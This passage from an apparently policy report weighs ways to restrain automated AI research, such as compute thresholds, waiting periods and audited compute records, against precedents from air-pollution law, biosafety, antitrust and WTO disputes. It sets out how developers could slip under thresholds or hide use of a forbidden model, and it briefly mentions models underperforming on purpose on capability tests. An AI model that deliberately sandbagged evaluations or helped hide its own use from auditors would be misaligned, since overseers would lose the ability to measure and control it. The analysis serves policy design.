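Better training methods have the opposite effect. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years at the slow rate, or about 5 × 10²⁰ at the fast rate. The latter is far below even the level at which the draft treaty described earlier would start monitoring. If the threshold is meant to cover models above a certain level of danger, it has to fall, perhaps very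 quickly. Eventually, training might take so few chips that nobody could monitor them.

A developer can also stay under a threshold on purpose, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to do so. Most involve work that a law might not count:

- **Fine-tuning.** Developers give a trained model further training on selected material. They usually need little computing power for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it at typically less than 1% of the original training.
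- **Reuse.** A developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, a method called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to ten times.
- **Expansion.** A developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76% of the computing power.
- **Longer running.** A developer lets the finished model use much more computing power on each question, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best.

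Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15% of the original training. Under that rule, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tune it with another 14%, which would bring the total just over the 10²⁶ threshold while only the original 9 × 10²⁵ counted. California's law avoids this by counting all of a developer's later fine-tuning. Distillation, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of an older one, is harder to deal with. If the older model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the new one takes 2 × 10²⁵, they exceed the threshold only when added together. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises the accounting recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out the older model's training.

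The most serious gap for a law on automated research is that firms can run a model for longer instead of training it more. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power on each answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training. That would be far too expensive for a chatbot with a billion users, but it might be worthwhile for a research agent if one good answer halves the cost of the next training run. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime measures training and none attaches duties to running a model.

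### Alternatives to a fixed number

The most obvious remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed an initial ban above 10²⁴ operations, with a conference at least once a year to review the figure, and wrote that the thresholds will need to come down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. An annual review would be adequate if efficiency improved threefold a year, but if it improved sixtyfold, the threshold would be far too high for most of each year.

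The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also slow the ageing of its limit on training compute by restricting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a strong model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, only four times the limit, and they expect models trained at the limit to become more capable before any treaty takes effect. The usefulness of this precise limit would depend on how well countries enforced a much vaguer ban on research.

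A rule could instead define the threshold by what a model can do. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That threshold would not have become outdated as training grew more efficient, because a more efficient model of equal ability would still have counted. But developers could have disputed the choice of benchmarks. The final bill went back to counting operations and added a minimum cost of $100 million. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders went further and suggested evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but there is no agreed unit for such limits.

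A law could instead restrict how companies divide their computing power, as California's proposed cap would. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. A percentage cap goes out of date more slowly than a cap on the number of operations because it doesn't depend on how many chips a company owns. Dean and Larsen admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities research, and would count work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

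Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid some of those arguments. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on "transparent" safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. With limited exceptions, a company would have to publish all the code and results from the transparent research, and it would be unlikely to want to publish a discovery that gave it a lead over its rivals. The auditor would check whether the work had been published, which is much easier than deciding whether it was really about safety. However, if work like the safety project also improved capabilities, publishing the method would make that gain available to every developer.

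### What this means for a waiting period

The embryo limit was hard to game largely because scientists had no close substitute for an older embryo, whereas Nvidia's customers could buy an A800, which did most of what they wanted an A100 for. The limit was also harder to game because the embryo's age came from an early record, made by people who had nothing yet to gain from changing it, and because an inspector could check the same embryo that the scientist was studying. By contrast, French employers reported their own headcounts when a low number benefited them, and Volkswagen's regulators tested a car that wasn't behaving as it normally did.

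A waiting period meets some of these criteria, since time is easy to measure and more efficient training does not change the length of a day. But the wait applies to a model, and a company has far more control over its models than a scientist has over an embryo's growth.

#### Small upgrades

If a five-point gain triggers a wait, a company could avoid waiting by making a series of four-point upgrades. The simplest way to prevent this is to compare each upgrade with the last model that completed a wait, rather than with the previous upgrade. The second four-point upgrade would then be eight points ahead and would have to wait. The company could still use the first immediately, so one would expect many upgrades of four points and very few of five or six.

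*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) describes two ways of writing the limit that do not need a minimum gain. A company could be allowed to use only models of a certain age, or only models no more capable than the best it had trained by a certain date. Suppose a company's best model scored 100 in January and improves by four points every month, and the law imposes a three-month lag. In June the company's newest model scores 120, but its researchers may use nothing above the 108 it had reached in March. The company gains nothing by splitting the improvement into smaller steps. However, someone has to measure capability, which brings back the problem of models that do badly on purpose.

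#### The end of training

A limit based on age avoids that measurement but needs a start date. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a company has a reason to declare training finished early and call all later work maintenance.

Rules for AI models need not depend on the date when training ends. *Questions for labs* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which the company tested a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch later improvements. A waiting period could also apply to each saved version of a model. Developers already save versions throughout training, and any change to a model's internal numbers produces a different file. With a 60-day wait, researchers could use a version saved on March 1 from April 30, and one saved on April 10 from June 9. An auditor with a secure register of the files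 would not have to judge when training had ended.

This would be about as close as a law on AI could come to counting days from fertilisation. It would be over-inclusive, because a change made only to correct a dangerous fault would restart the clock. It would also miss improvements that leave the file unchanged, such as running the old model for longer on each problem or using better software to coordinate agents.

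#### The slightly weaker model

A company that obeys the waiting period can still do research with its previous model. If it finishes a new model every 60 days and must wait 60 days before using each one, its researchers always work with a model that is 60 to 120 days old, instead of 0 to 60.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of waiting periods. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is longer than a single wait because slower research on one model also postpones those that follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days, with median delays of about two months to the full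 automation of AI research and three and a half to five months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would. Lifland's also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If companies could avoid it with small upgrades, the delay would be shorter.

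A longer wait would make the permitted model a worse substitute. Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine months. Lifland and Dean also consider a freeze, which would bar companies from using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research, however old the model was. This would stop the permitted models from improving, but it would need a reliable capability test and someone with the authority to decide when to lift the freeze.

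#### Hidden use

All these versions of the rule assume that an auditor can tell which model the researchers are using. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a simple delay on internal use requires verified records of a company's computing, because the company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. A French employer that declared 49 staff when it had 55 hid the excess in a similar way.

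Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error in such records to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. That would be accurate enough to enforce a limit on how a company divides its computing power, but it is less adequate for a ban on using one particular model. If a company with ten million processor-hours a month could hide 6% of them, it would have 600,000 hidden hours a month. The agents that invented training methods in the sixth case used 4,000 a week, so the company could run about 35 such projects at once.

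## What happens when courts and agencies apply a vague standard?

An AI company that called its later training "maintenance" to avoid a new waiting period would be repeating an argument American power companies have made for decades. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set pollution limits for new power plants but exempted existing ones unless their owners modified them. Congress defined a modification as "any physical change" that increases a plant's pollution. Read literally, that could include replacing a leaky pipe, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excused "routine" maintenance, repair and replacement. An owner whose replacements all counted as routine might never have to install expensive modern pollution controls.

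### The Port Washington plant

The Wisconsin Electric Power Company ran a plant at Port Washington with five coal-burning units dating from 1935 to 1950. By the 1980s, cracks in the steam drums had made one unit too dangerous to run. The company proposed to replace four drums, each sixty feet long, along with air heaters and other parts, shutting down each unit for nine months. The work would cost at least $70.5 million and keep the plant running until 2010 instead of retiring it in the 1990s as planned. The project needed a state commission's approval, and state officials asked the EPA whether it also needed a federal permit.

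The EPA decides whether work is routine by weighing its nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost to reach a "common-sense finding". It found that this project was not routine, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990). The company had never replaced a comparable drum at any of its coal plants. It pointed to forty air heaters that other plants had replaced without losing their exemption, but the EPA answered that those heaters were of different types, and the court deferred to the agency on the engineering.

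The Port Washington dispute had lasted two and a half years, from the company's application in July 1987 to the ruling in January 1990, and the ruling did not end it. The court rejected part of the EPA's method for calculating how much pollution would increase, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case (1990). AI research moves fast enough that a dispute this long could easily outlast the research method in question.

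The EPA's factors would also give an uncertain answer in the fourth of the six cases, where an agent rewrites the training software. The job looks routine because it is small and cheap, and engineers often tune such software. But it halves the cost of every later training run. An agency that gave the most weight to cost and extent would allow it, while one that gave the most weight to purpose might not.

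### Suing over past repairs

After the Port Washington ruling, owners could still ask the EPA whether planned work was routine, and some did. The EPA's index of its replies includes questions about replacing steam turbines and fitting about 1,060 new tubes in a boiler. But an owner who felt confident the work was routine could go ahead without asking, and for years the agency concentrated on other industries.

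That changed in the 1990s. The Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, a critical account from a libertarian research group, reports that in 1994 the EPA moved enforcement from the divisions that wrote the rules to a dedicated unit, which then sued over maintenance that plants had done over the years. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000) says the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits on November 3, 1999. The suits targeted 17 plants, according to projectfinance.law's *Older Power Plants Under Siege For Air Emissions*, and the EPA also ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to fit pollution controls at seven more. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007), a later economic study of the campaign, puts the number of plants whose owners the EPA sued that year higher, at 46.

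The Congressional Research Service asked at the time whether the result would be lower emissions or "just costly litigation". *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (2019) reports that the campaign eventually brought a third of the country's coal-fired plants under consent decrees, settlements that a court can enforce. Pollution fell sharply after the settlements, and so did local death rates from heart and lung disease. Electricity prices seem to have risen in regulated markets, so customers probably paid much of the cost.

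Researchers agree less about what the threat of a lawsuit achieved. In the published version of their study (2009), Keohane and colleagues estimated each plant's risk of being sued from its past emissions and investments. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose risk was one standard deviation higher. An earlier version of *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) reports that plants vulnerable to tougher enforcement spent less on equipment, with no discernible effect on emissions. The evidence that settlements cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear of being sued under the standard did.

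Meanwhile the old plants kept running. Bialek (2022) estimates that the exempted boilers would have emitted a third less sulphur dioxide if the rules for new plants had covered them, and that the extra emissions did up to $65 billion of damage a year. Congress chose to exempt old plants, so the vagueness of "routine" accounts for only part of that damage. But any AI law that treats old and new models differently risks a similar problem. If only new models have to wait, a company has a reason to keep rebuilding an old one.

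### An attempt to substitute a number

In 2003 the EPA decided that its case-by-case approach was doing harm. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-Attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2003), which explains a new rule, describes the choices of an owner who can't tell whether a replacement is routine. The owner can apply for a permit and probably have to pay for expensive controls, go ahead and risk a large fine, or wait for a ruling, which takes time and money. Otherwise the owner can patch up the old part, or fit an inferior one and run the plant less. The EPA believed this uncertainty discouraged even repairs it would have approved, making plants less safe and efficient.

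The EPA was arguing for its own rule, but Bushnell and Wolfram's finding about investment supports part of its case. Their finding on emissions does not support the agency's suggestion that a clearer rule might make the air cleaner.

Under the new rule, an owner could replace a part with an equivalent one if the replacement cost no more than 20% of the value of the unit it belonged to, left the unit's basic design unchanged, and kept the unit within its existing emission limits. This rule was much easier to apply than weighing five factors, and far more generous to owners. Wisconsin Electric had estimated that its air heaters would cost less than 6% of the cost of a new plant, so they would probably have passed the cost test.

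The rule never took effect. The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended it two days before it was due to start and struck it down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges called it a "bright-line rule", but they objected to its conflict with the statute, not to its precision. Congress had written "any physical change", and the rule would have excused many physical changes that increased pollution. Because of the word "any", the agency could overlook only trifling increases. More than two years after the EPA issued its number, power companies were still subject to the five factors.

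Congress could have written the 20% limit into the Act itself. Drafting an AI law broadly and relying on an agency to add sensible exceptions later carries the risk seen in this case. If a statute forbade "any" use of a new model to enhance later ones, a court might not let the agency exempt data filters, even if everyone thought the filters were harmless.

### Who decides that an experiment is dangerous?

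Some biologists alter viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them more dangerous, often to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. In January 2012 scientists working on H5N1 bird flu agreed to pause certain experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. The US government stopped funding a broader group of such experiments in 2014. It resumed funding in 2017 under a new framework in which the agency considering a grant decided whether to send the project for higher-level review. That review therefore depended on a first judgement by officials who might already want to fund the work.

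A 2024 policy combined this framework with another for research that people could misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the policy was due to start on May 6, 2025, and that universities and other institutions had prepared for it. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), saw no practical reason for the delay, according to Reason (2025). The replacement came out almost eleven months late, on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

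The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) moves in the opposite direction from the EPA's 20% rule. Earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, but the new policy depends on what the research might lead to (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The policy names seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment. The government will not fund an experiment that has "a substantial risk" of producing one of them if the result could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

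A project that only might meet this definition can go ahead after review. The policy covers outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those they consider possible but highly unlikely, but it gives no percentages. If an experiment has a 2% chance of making a virus spread more easily, one careful scientist might consider that non-trivial and send it for review, while another might consider it highly unlikely and proceed without one.

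The scientist first makes this judgement in a written statement, which an official at their institution certifies. The funding agency then checks the statement. If the project might be dangerous, a committee at the institution helps assess it, and a single national body advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. The national body may also audit up to 25% of the statements claiming that a project falls outside the definition.

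Suppose scientists submit 2,000 such statements in a year and 12 are wrong. If the body audits 500 at random and never makes a mistake, it should find about three of the 12. The funding agencies would have to notice the other nine. A 25% chance of being audited is still enough to worry a scientist who is tempted to lie, because someone who deliberately makes a false statement can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

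Honest scientists can face the same penalty for failing to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody expected. In the economic model described earlier, a large fixed penalty for crossing an unclear line tends to make people give up harmless work. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' fears that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. There is little evidence yet on either point. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The president's suspension of funding for potentially dangerous experiments continues until the new reviews are in place.

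The policy is enforced mostly through federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping privately funded experiments would take new legislation. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so an AI law could not rely on the threat of withdrawing grants. It could still adopt the policy's written statements and random audits. A developer would have to state in advance that a project was not automated AI research, and someone at the company would be accountable if the statement was false.

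### Antitrust cases that end at the first step

Antitrust law has a much longer record, and it applies a rule and a standard side by side. The text of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids every agreement that restrains trade. Nearly all contracts restrain trade a little. For example, a bakery that agrees to buy its flour from one mill will buy less from the others. In 1911 the Supreme Court therefore limited the Act to unreasonable restraints.

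Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, "per se", meaning that the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which despite its name is a standard. *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier, 2009) describes how it works. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement significantly harms competition, for example by raising prices. The defendant must then show that it also helps competition. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can argue that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefits. The judge weighs the benefits against the harm only if these steps don't settle the case.

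Judges hardly ever get that far. Carrier's counts cover final judgments in federal cases, and *Rule or Reason?* (Carrier and Lemley 2025) extends them to 2021.

| Period | Final judgments | Cases in which the judge weighed benefits against harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1999 | 495 | 20 |
| 1999 to 2009 | 222 | 5 |
| 2009 to 2021 | 180 | 1 |

The plaintiff lost at the first step in 215 of the 222 cases from the middle period. Defendants won 221 of the cases overall. The one they lost was a government case against Visa and MasterCard, which had barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

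These figures make the standard look weaker than it is. Carrier left out settlements, jury verdicts that judges did not review, and rulings that allowed a case to continue. A plaintiff with strong evidence is more likely to survive the early stages, and the defendant then has good reason to settle. Weak claims are therefore probably overrepresented among the 222 cases.

Even so, a company's lawyers would notice the pattern. Suppose an agreement would bring a company $50 million, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $500 million. If the chance of losing is one in 222, the expected cost of being sued is about $2.3 million, too little to deter the company. The chance would have to be one in ten for the expected cost to equal the gain. If one lawsuit in five also ended in a $100 million settlement, the expected cost would rise by $20 million to about $22 million, still less than half the gain.

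Carrier has defended the rule of reason against the charge that it is indeterminate. Carrier's figures support that defense, since a lawyer who predicted a win for the defendant in all 222 cases would have been wrong only once. But a standard can be predictable without deterring much. The courts in these cases resemble the undiscerning court in the earlier example, which gave the company little reason to hold back.

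Carrier and Lemley think judges avoid weighing benefits against harms because it seems hard. The evidence is full of economics, few judges are economists, and a ruling that the plaintiff has failed at the first step ends the case. An official who had to weigh the benefits of an AI training method against its dangers would be similarly tempted to avoid the task, and would have less experience to draw on.

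### Who has to prove what

The EPA won its dispute over "routine," while antitrust plaintiffs nearly always lose over "unreasonable," which is about equally vague. Much of the difference comes from who had to prove what. Wisconsin Electric needed an exemption from a very broad law, and the court would overturn the EPA's refusal only if it was plainly unsound. An antitrust plaintiff has to show significant harm before the defendant has to justify its conduct.

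Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal for AI, because the company holds most of the evidence. If an agency had to prove that a research programme posed an "unreasonable risk", and the company had kept the relevant results secret, the case could end at the first step, as antitrust cases do. If the company instead had to prove that its programme was safe, missing evidence would count against it. That would suit the sixth case, where agents invent training methods in batches of twenty, but it would be a heavy burden on the code-completion tool. A law could require companies to prove safety only for projects above a certain size, but companies would then have a reason to stay just below that size.

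The burden of proof matters only once somebody brings a case. The EPA heard about Port Washington because Wisconsin required the company to seek approval. Owners who decided that their work was routine could run their rebuilt plants for years before anyone sued. A standard that relies on self-reporting therefore puts companies that ask for a ruling at a disadvantage, because they have to wait while others carry on. Competition between AI companies would make that disadvantage larger.

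### Changes of government and of judicial opinion

The Clean Air Act's definition of a modification was the same in 2003 as in the 1970s, but its practical meaning had changed more than once. Under President Clinton, the EPA sued over repairs it had long left alone. It then tried to exempt much of the same kind of work under President Bush. In May 2026, under President Trump, the agency proposed letting developers of data centres and power plants start some construction before they had an air permit, as Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants before air permits*. Opponents write in Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposed Rule* that the plan would reverse more than four decades of consistent practice.

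Governments can change precise rules too, but those changes are easier to see. The EPA had to publish its 20% limit and defend it in court, where it lost. But it could decide which power plants to investigate, and how hard, without changing its regulations. An agency could similarly reinterpret a phrase such as "significantly greater capabilities" in an AI law after an election, and developers might find out only when it started or stopped bringing cases.

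Courts can make a standard firmer over time. The Supreme Court explained in 1982 that once judges have seen enough of one kind of agreement to be confident it will fail the rule of reason, they can condemn it automatically. Carrier and Lemley say the list of these per se offences grew this way for decades. It also grew because companies kept inventing new ways to restrain trade, such as when clothing designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their work.

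The list of per se rules has shrunk over the last fifty years. In 1911 the Supreme Court condemned manufacturers who set minimum prices for shops selling their goods, and in 2007 it moved such agreements to the rule of reason. Carrier and Lemley accept that some of the older per se rules were bad economics, but they also blame an ideological belief that antitrust enforcement does more harm than good. They add that judges now hesitate to apply even the surviving per se rules when conduct takes a slightly new form or appears in a new industry. Most conduct in AI research takes a new form every year, so a court that hesitant would seldom turn its experience into rules.

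### Conduct nobody had foreseen

The best argument for standards is that they have covered conduct their drafters could not have listed. When the EPA looked for a precedent for the Port Washington project, it found no renovation of similar scale at any power plant in the country. The Seventh Circuit supposed that power companies had usually replaced old plants at the end of their lives instead of rebuilding them. A drafter in 1970 would have had little reason to include such a project in a list of banned ones.

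An existing precise rule would have missed Wisconsin Electric's project. Under that rule, a plant counted as new if its owner spent more than half the cost of building a comparable one on replacement parts. The company argued that this rule should settle whether the project's size and cost mattered, and that the cost of its air heaters was far below the limit. The court disagreed because the 50% rule applied whether or not pollution rose, whereas the law on modifications covered any physical change that increased pollution, whatever it cost. The company also argued that swapping worn parts for similar new ones was not a physical change. The court answered that this reading would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" from the Act's requirements. The US rule on chip exports had no general clause like the one on modifications, and Nvidia sold the A800 for most of a year before officials rewrote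 the rule.

The Sherman Act shows the same strength over a longer period. Congress passed it in 1890, and its general words could still be used against an agreement about credit cards more than a century later. In biology, the 2026 policy can cover a newly discovered virus without anyone having to add it to a list. It also covers mirror organisms, which do not occur in nature and are built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells.

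A standard can cover conduct that no one foresaw, but enforcement may come too late to prevent the harm. Most of the power plants in the 1999 lawsuits had been polluting for years by the time their owners settled, and the settlements couldn't undo that pollution. If agents had already used a forbidden training method to build a much more capable model, a ruling against the company might not undo the harm either. The EPA could answer before work began at Port Washington because Wisconsin law required the company to ask first.

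## What does the record of international trade panels show?

The US government can fine a power company or shut its plant if the company disobeys a court. Governments have no such authority over one another, yet a ban on automated AI research would probably have to bind several of them. Trade agreements already try to bind governments, and most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, calls the WTO's system probably the busiest in the world for settling disputes between states. Governments filed 573 complaints under it between 1995 and the end of 2016.

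### From complaint to retaliation

A government that thinks another has broken a trade agreement must first ask for talks. If 60 days pass without a settlement, it can request a panel of three experts, or occasionally five, who act as judges. According to *Dispute Settlement Procedures under WTO*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry, the accused government can block this request only once. The two sides help choose the panellists, and the WTO's director-general appoints them if the sides can't agree.

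The panel's report takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so rejection almost never happens. Until December 2019, either side could first appeal to the Appellate Body, a permanent group of seven people.

A losing government must bring its law into line with the agreement, and the WTO usually allows it between eight and 15 months. If the winner thinks the changes are inadequate, it can return to a panel. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The WTO limits this retaliation to the amount of harm the violation is causing. Bown and Reynolds (2017) explain that, in a standard economic model, retaliation at that level should cancel what the violator gains by shifting world prices in its favour. The loser owes nothing for harm it did before the ruling.

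A case is supposed to take about a year without an appeal and 15 months with one. Reich found that complaints from 1995 to 1999 that reached a panel ruling took 23 months on average, and those from 2007 to 2011 took 28, although the later period had fewer cases and fewer appeals. These averages exclude the time to comply. South Korea complained in August 2013 about American duties on its washing machines, and the United States had until December 2017 to comply. The table lists the longest stages, using figures from the Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied*.

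| Stage | Limit on paper | Washing-machine case |
|---|---|---|
| From setting up the panel to its public report | 9 months | 779 days, or nearly 26 months |
| Appeal | 90 days | 141 days |
| Time to comply | A "reasonable period" | 15 months |

### How many losing governments comply?

The WTO says that members comply with about 90% of rulings. Reich puts the rate at about 80%, counting a government as compliant unless a winner asked to retaliate against it. Winners asked to do so in 27 of the 141 disputes in which a panel or the Appellate Body found a violation between 1995 and 2015. *Legalization and Compliance* (Kucik, Peritz and Puig, 2022) looked for actual changes of policy and found that losing governments made them by the deadline in only 75 of 158 cases, or 48%. Compliance took an average of 485 days, compared with an average deadline of 335.

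These figures are consistent because they measure compliance differently. A government that changes its law a year late has complied by Reich's measure if the winner waited patiently, but it has not complied on time by the stricter measure. Reich's measure also counts a government as compliant if the winner gave up.

A change in the law may not restore trade, either. *Do WTO disputes actually increase trade?* (Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc, 2016) found that losing a dispute generally did not lead a country to import more of the disputed product.

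All these rates describe a small and unusual set of cases. Kucik and colleagues report that governments adopted more than 12,000 protectionist policies between 2009 and 2020 but filed only 220 disputes. Many of those policies may have been legal, but a government also has reason to pick its cases carefully, and the accused side loses more than 90% of those that reach a ruling. The compliance rates also leave out complaints that end in talks, because these produce no ruling to comply with. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) gave a similar warning about the system that preceded the WTO, since very little of what governments did reached a formal proceeding. The true rate of obedience to trade law could be higher or lower than these figures.

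A government can also comply after it has got much of what it wanted. In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario began paying higher prices for renewable energy to companies that used local equipment. Japan and the EU complained, and Canada lost, appealed and lost again. Ontario resisted until the threat of retaliation forced a change. Peritz (2023), in *Book Talk*, says that by then the delay had given the province much of what it wanted.

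Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $100 million a year to a domestic industry. If the government loses the case after 28 months and takes another 11 to comply, the industry keeps about $325 million, and the government is still counted in the statistics as having complied on time.

Reich suspects that governments often delay deliberately. By the end of 2016, panels had reviewed 36 attempts at compliance and found 33 inadequate, which would be surprising if the losing governments had simply misunderstood their obligations. But winning governments have little reason to challenge changes that are plainly adequate, so the high failure rate may partly reflect which cases they bring.

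### Shrimp and sea turtles

Trade agreements generally forbid import bans but make exceptions, including one for conserving natural resources that can run out. A country that relies on an exception must not use it for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". This is a standard because the text does not list what counts as unjustifiable.

In 1989 the United States banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm sea turtles. A country could usually avoid the ban only by requiring its trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets. American trawlers had to use them too. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained in October 1996.

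In its 1998 ruling on the case, the WTO Appellate Body asked whether the United States had discriminated, whether the discrimination was arbitrary or unjustifiable, and whether it was between countries in the same conditions. The United States argued that a genuine conservation purpose could justify treating countries differently. The judges accepted that the ban served conservation, but held that a good purpose did not excuse how a country pursued it.

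They objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, agreeing a turtle convention in 1996, but had made no comparable effort with the Asian countries. According to the WTO's account of the case, it had also given the western countries technical and financial help and more time to adopt the devices. They also objected that it had required every exporting country to adopt essentially the same programme as its own.

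The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines so that a country could qualify with a different programme that protected turtles about as well. It also opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument because such a requirement would have given every other country in the talks a veto over whether the United States could comply. The judges compared the American effort to negotiate with the earlier one in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, taking account of the conferences American officials had supported and the draft they had circulated. They found the two efforts comparable and let the revised measure stand.

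The standard worked well here, if slowly. Five years after the first complaint, the turtles were still protected and the exporters had fairer terms. A rule against all import bans would have ended that protection, while a rule permitting every conservation measure would have left the Asian exporters at a disadvantage. An AI treaty could use a similar test. For example, a government might exempt safety research, such as the fifth of the six cases, but only when its own companies do it. An adjudicator could accept the exemption and order the government to extend it to foreign laboratories working in the country.

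Careful reasoning did not win over the public, however. Musto and Redgwell's *United States—Shrimp* recounts how hundreds of people in turtle costumes marched through Seattle during a WTO conference in November 1999. They were protesting against the effects of trade on the environment, and particularly against the 1998 ruling, even though it had accepted that countries may restrict imports to protect turtles.

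### Hormones in beef

Since 1989, the EU has banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and a panel found that it was not based on science, a risk assessment or international standards, according to the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. The EU appealed and lost, but kept the ban.

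In July 1999 the United States and Canada began to retaliate. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* gives the levels as US$116.8 million and CN$11.3 million. The American figure was annual and came to about 31 cents for each of the EU's roughly 375 million inhabitants. A government that believed its voters wanted the ban could easily accept that cost.

In 2004 the EU claimed that it had removed the illegal measure and that the retaliation should end. The Appellate Body held in 2008 that the EU had not established this, according to InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008). The Congressional Research Service describes a partial resolution in which the EU kept its ban but admitted a limited quantity of beef certified as hormone-free.

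The United States could obey the shrimp ruling and still protect turtles, but the EU could obey the hormones ruling only by finding better scientific support for its ban or by admitting the meat it wanted to keep out. Governments and companies would probably respond similarly to AI rulings. A developer might readily obey an order to have people review each training method for longer, but resist an order to abandon the method that had put it ahead.

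### The charge that judges made law

The disputes that did most to turn the United States against the Appellate Body were about how to calculate duties on dumped goods. A company "dumps" its goods when it sells them abroad for less than it charges at home, and the importing country may impose a duty to make up the difference. Suppose a steelmaker charges $100 a tonne at home and sells four tonnes in the United States for $90, $95, $105 and $110. Its average American price is also $100, so on average it isn't dumping. But American officials used a method called zeroing, which ignored the extra $5 and $10 on the two higher-priced sales. That left a shortfall of $15 on total sales of $400, so the company could face a duty of 3.75%.

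The United States argued that the agreement on dumping was ambiguous enough to allow zeroing. When Mexico challenged the practice in a case about stainless steel, Mexico said that panels should follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. The United States answered that WTO members had never agreed to make rulings binding in later cases. The Appellate Body sided with Mexico. The United States missed its April 2009 deadline to comply and reached only a partial settlement four years later.

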